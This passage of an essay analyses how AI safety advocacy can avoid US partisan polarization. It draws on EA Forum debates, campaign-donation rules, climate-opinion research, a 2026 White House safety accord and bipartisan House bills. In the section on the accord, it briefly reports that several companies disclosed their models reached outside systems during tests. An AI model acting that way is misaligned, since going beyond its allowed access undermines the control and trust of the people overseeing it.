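A contributor to the EA Forum listed ways to keep AI safety from becoming a party issue. Advocates should keep the cause from being identified with any single group by recruiting experts and politicians of both parties to sign statements together, and by giving journalists of different leanings the same early access to research. They should stay neutral toward AI ethics researchers, whom many people associate with the left, without seeming hostile to them. The contributor also wanted AI companies to report safety incidents to a confidential database, as pilots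 do, so that politicians would at least argue from the same facts.

The contributor's own example shows how little control advocates have over whether an issue becomes partisan. For decades Americans treated gun control largely as a question of preventing crime. Then, at the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention, members who wanted to fight gun laws took over the organization, which had concentrated on hunting and marksmanship. Supporters of gun control could not have prevented this by choosing better words. Similarly, a well-funded group or a president can make AI a partisan issue however carefully safety advocates behave.

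Leicht criticizes many advocates for wanting bipartisan support without giving anything up for it. In 2023 experts could present themselves as neutral guides, because politicians admitted they knew little about AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several experts, set up an AI safety institute and held an international summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and an aide could find out in minutes which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Some advocates responded by renaming their work "AI security", which sounds better to Republicans. Leicht doubts that this fools anyone, because a senator will notice if the proposals are the same, and the advocate will then have to explain what changed.

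He concluded that advocates would have to give something up, such as a demand that Republicans dislike. He also warned them not to support state bills or oppose data centers, because opponents would blame the whole movement for whatever went wrong. The warning about state bills now looks too pessimistic. California's SB 53 became law without much damage to the movement, and the main bipartisan bill in the House has similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports.

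Giving each party a different message is honest as long as both messages describe the same bill. When Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft law in June 2026, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) quoted Obernolte on promoting innovation and American leadership, and Trahan on the threats AI poses to national security and safety. Either could have made the other's statement without contradicting their own. A group that told Republicans its audits would speed AI up and told Democrats the same audits would slow it down would be contradicting itself.

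### What a donation can cost

A group with allies in both parties also needs staff whom both parties would hire, and public donation records make this harder. Federal campaigns must report the name, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, and the government publishes these records. Someone who gave $500 to Alex Bores in 2026 will still appear in them when applying for a job in 2030.

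The law bars managers from considering party when they fill ordinary civil service jobs. Political appointees have no such protection, and they often have more influence over AI policy. Stein-Perlman's warning about donations therefore matters most for people who want political appointments.

A single donation adds little to a campaign. In 2026 an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, while the safety side's super PACs spent $15 million on Bores, equal to about 4,300 donations of that size. The comparison understates a donation's effect, because campaigns can buy advertising more cheaply than super PACs can. Even so, a researcher with a real chance of a White House job should probably value that chance more than the donation's effect, while a software engineer who will never work in government loses almost nothing by giving.

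Partisan donations also hurt the movement. Most effective altruists lean left, so if they donate according to their politics, few will be left whom a Republican administration would consider hiring. But it is a lot to ask people to stay out of elections for a job they may never get, and doing so leaves politics to those who have already chosen a side.

### Joining the left

In early 2025 an effective altruist argued on the EA Forum that the movement contradicted itself. Its members expected AI to transform nearly everything, yet thought careful wording could keep the issue out of party politics. The writer believed the companies and investors who wanted fast AI development had allied themselves with the right, so opposition to AI would end up on the left, which already distrusts big business and favors regulation. The writer predicted that if effective altruists refused to accept this, some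 other left-wing movement would lead the opposition and leave them behind.

The prediction about other movements was good. By 2026 unions, local campaigns against data centers and AI populists had far more people than the safety groups. A commenter recommended an alliance with organized labor, arguing that unions will always be larger than a group like PauseAI and that people who lose their jobs to AI will naturally turn to them.

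Several replies pointed out problems with the plan. One was that many progressives who dislike AI also consider it overhyped, which makes them unreliable allies on rules for future systems. Another reply used the movement's own idea of neglectedness to argue that an extra advocate can do more good on the right if the left will oppose AI companies anyway. Technology executives don't control opinion on the right either. Republicans had just quarreled publicly over visas for foreign engineers, with executives on one side and nationalists on the other.

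Congress is a bigger obstacle. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Donald Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. After that, a party-line law would normally need a Democratic president, a Democratic House and 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats have controlled the presidency and both chambers in only 6 of the 46 years from 1981 to 2026.

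A party can pass some budget measures without the 60 votes the Senate usually requires, but the other party can undo them the same way. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 put roughly $370 billion into climate and energy, about ten times as much as the quiet law of 2020, and passed without any Republican votes. Republicans ended many of its tax credits early in July 2025, also without votes from the other party. The Affordable Care Act, another party-line law, survived a Republican repeal attempt in 2017, largely because millions of people would have lost their health insurance. An AI safety law would have fewer such defenders, since nobody could identify a catastrophe it had prevented.

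Whether joining the left is worth it depends heavily on how soon AI becomes dangerous. A party-line law is the better goal only if

$$P_{\text{party}} \times V_{\text{party}} > P_{\text{both}} \times V_{\text{both}}$$

where $P$ is the chance that the law passes in time and $V$ is how much good it would do. Suppose a strong party-line law is worth 100, and a weaker bipartisan one is worth 40 and has a 30% chance of passing soon. The bipartisan effort is then worth 12. If Democrats have a 35% chance of full control in 2029, and a 50% chance of passing the law if they get it, the partisan effort is worth 17.5. But if there is only an even chance that 2029 is early enough, its value falls to about 8.8. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect dangerous AI within a few years have the most to lose by waiting for one party to win everything.

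Individuals can take sides without the whole field doing so. One left-wing member of the EA Forum did not want to pretend to be conservative, or to make conservatives pretend to be leftists, and suggested that each group support the other's work without coordinating it. This would probably work better than a single approach if the groups are separate and don't attack each other's allies.

### How climate change divided Americans

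In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the growing gap.

The best-supported explanation is that voters followed politicians. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto climate treaty in late 1997. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved toward the president's position and strong Republicans away from it. Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' statements and votes, along with the state of the economy, influenced public concern much more than extreme weather did.

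Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news stories carried more climate messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republicans became more skeptical after Democratic messages became more common. Many Republicans seem to have formed their position by noticing which side Democrats were on. If advocates join the left, then, prominent Democratic support might push Republican voters away even if Republican leaders say nothing.

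Industry campaigns also contributed to polarization over climate change. Justin Farrell examined more than 40,000 texts from 1993 to 2013 by 164 organizations skeptical of climate change. Those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarizing material. His findings don't show how many voters the texts reached or persuaded, but politicians and commentators could have passed the arguments on.

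The third explanation is that people reject a problem because they dislike the solution. In a 2014 experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures after reading about a free-market solution, but only 22% did after reading about government regulation. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the solution. The science was the same in both cases, so better evidence alone wouldn't have closed the gap among Republicans.

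### Where AI differs

AI resembles climate change in some of the most important ways, since companies are spending heavily against regulation and a president calls the danger a hoax. Opinion may also be dividing faster than it did on climate change. The gap between the parties in worry about climate change grew by about two points a year from 2000 to 2017, while the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI ending humanity grew by almost seven points a year from 2023 to 2026. The two measures are too different for a precise comparison, but AI advocates shouldn't count on having 20 years before opinion becomes as divided as it is on climate change.

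Other differences favor AI safety. Most oil companies opposed limits on carbon emissions in the 1990s, while the heads of several leading AI companies have asked for a slower pace. Republican politicians are divided too, and Ted Cruz and Steve Bannon have both expressed alarm. A safety rule for a handful of developers wouldn't raise the price of gasoline or electricity, so fewer voters would feel they were paying for it.

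The response to ozone loss shows that an environmental danger doesn't have to divide the parties. Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone, and in 1988 the Senate approved it 83 to 0. The chemicals were a small part of the economy, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes.

The precedent that fits AI depends on the policy. Outside audits resemble the ozone treaty, because a few large companies can pay for them and keep selling their products. A long halt to developing more capable AI looks much more like ending the use of oil, since the companies' value depends on what they build next. Advocates of such a halt should therefore expect opposition as strong as climate policy has faced, even if they handle both parties perfectly.

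### The White House accord

The Trump administration's actions in September 2026 were a test of whether a policy can survive an attack on its advocates. In the middle of the month, its officials called effective altruism dystopian and fear of AI a hoax. On September 29, five days after Curi and Caputo reported on the memo attacking Dario Amodei, Amodei signed a safety agreement with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. The "super intelligence" in the title is the administration's new name for all AI.

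The accord asks companies to monitor their models' alignment and to have outsiders check the results, which safety advocates had wanted for years. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Agreed in September | Dates set in December |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment | Publish a plan by December 31, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
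| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by December 31 |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one by December 31, with no date for finishing an audit |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The task force's vice chairs include Emil Michael, one of the officials who attacked effective altruism, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helped start Leading the Future. Officials can evidently be hostile to a movement and still adopt something it recommends.

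However, they gave it no legal force. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, describes the vice president praising cooperation with the companies as an alternative to regulating them. Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. An official who thinks effective altruists want to control technology can accept the accord because it gives nobody outside the companies any control.

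The accord also had causes unrelated to how advocates presented themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and the accord specifically says that models shouldn't do this. Several signatories had asked for a slower pace that month, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The administration might have signed the same document even if effective altruism had never existed.

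The accord supports Leicht's view of what advocates give up for bipartisan appeal. The White House renamed the subject, but it also made voluntary the measures that advocates wanted to make compulsory. The choice of auditors will show whether the attacks still matter. If a company hires METR and the administration accepts it, officials will have separated the policy from its advocates quite thoroughly. An objection based on METR's connections would mean that the attacks had shaped the policy. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and a bill in the House would already do much of that.

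### Bipartisan bills in Congress

That bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates attacked it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that one safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. The draft had a sponsor from each party, but many Democrats didn't think federal audits were worth giving up their states' laws.

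On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the larger draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. The largest developers would have to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, while smaller ones would have lighter duties. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes Obernolte as promising "clear rules of the road". The sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, so the argument over state laws continued.

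By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On September 16, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them had the same main requirements as the FRONTIER Act.

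Committees often approve bills that never get a floor vote, so this record shows that some Republicans and Democrats can agree on a text, but not that their leaders will spend time on it. The same week, the House did pass a bill about data centers' energy costs. It only requires state regulators to consider a standard under which data centers would pay the full cost of new power, but it addresses electricity bills, which voters complain about every month.

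Any AI bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then decide what reaches the floor of either chamber, which should make it easier to require audits and harder to pass a freeze on state laws. But Republicans who want one national standard may not vote for audits without that freeze, and Trump would have to sign any compromise.
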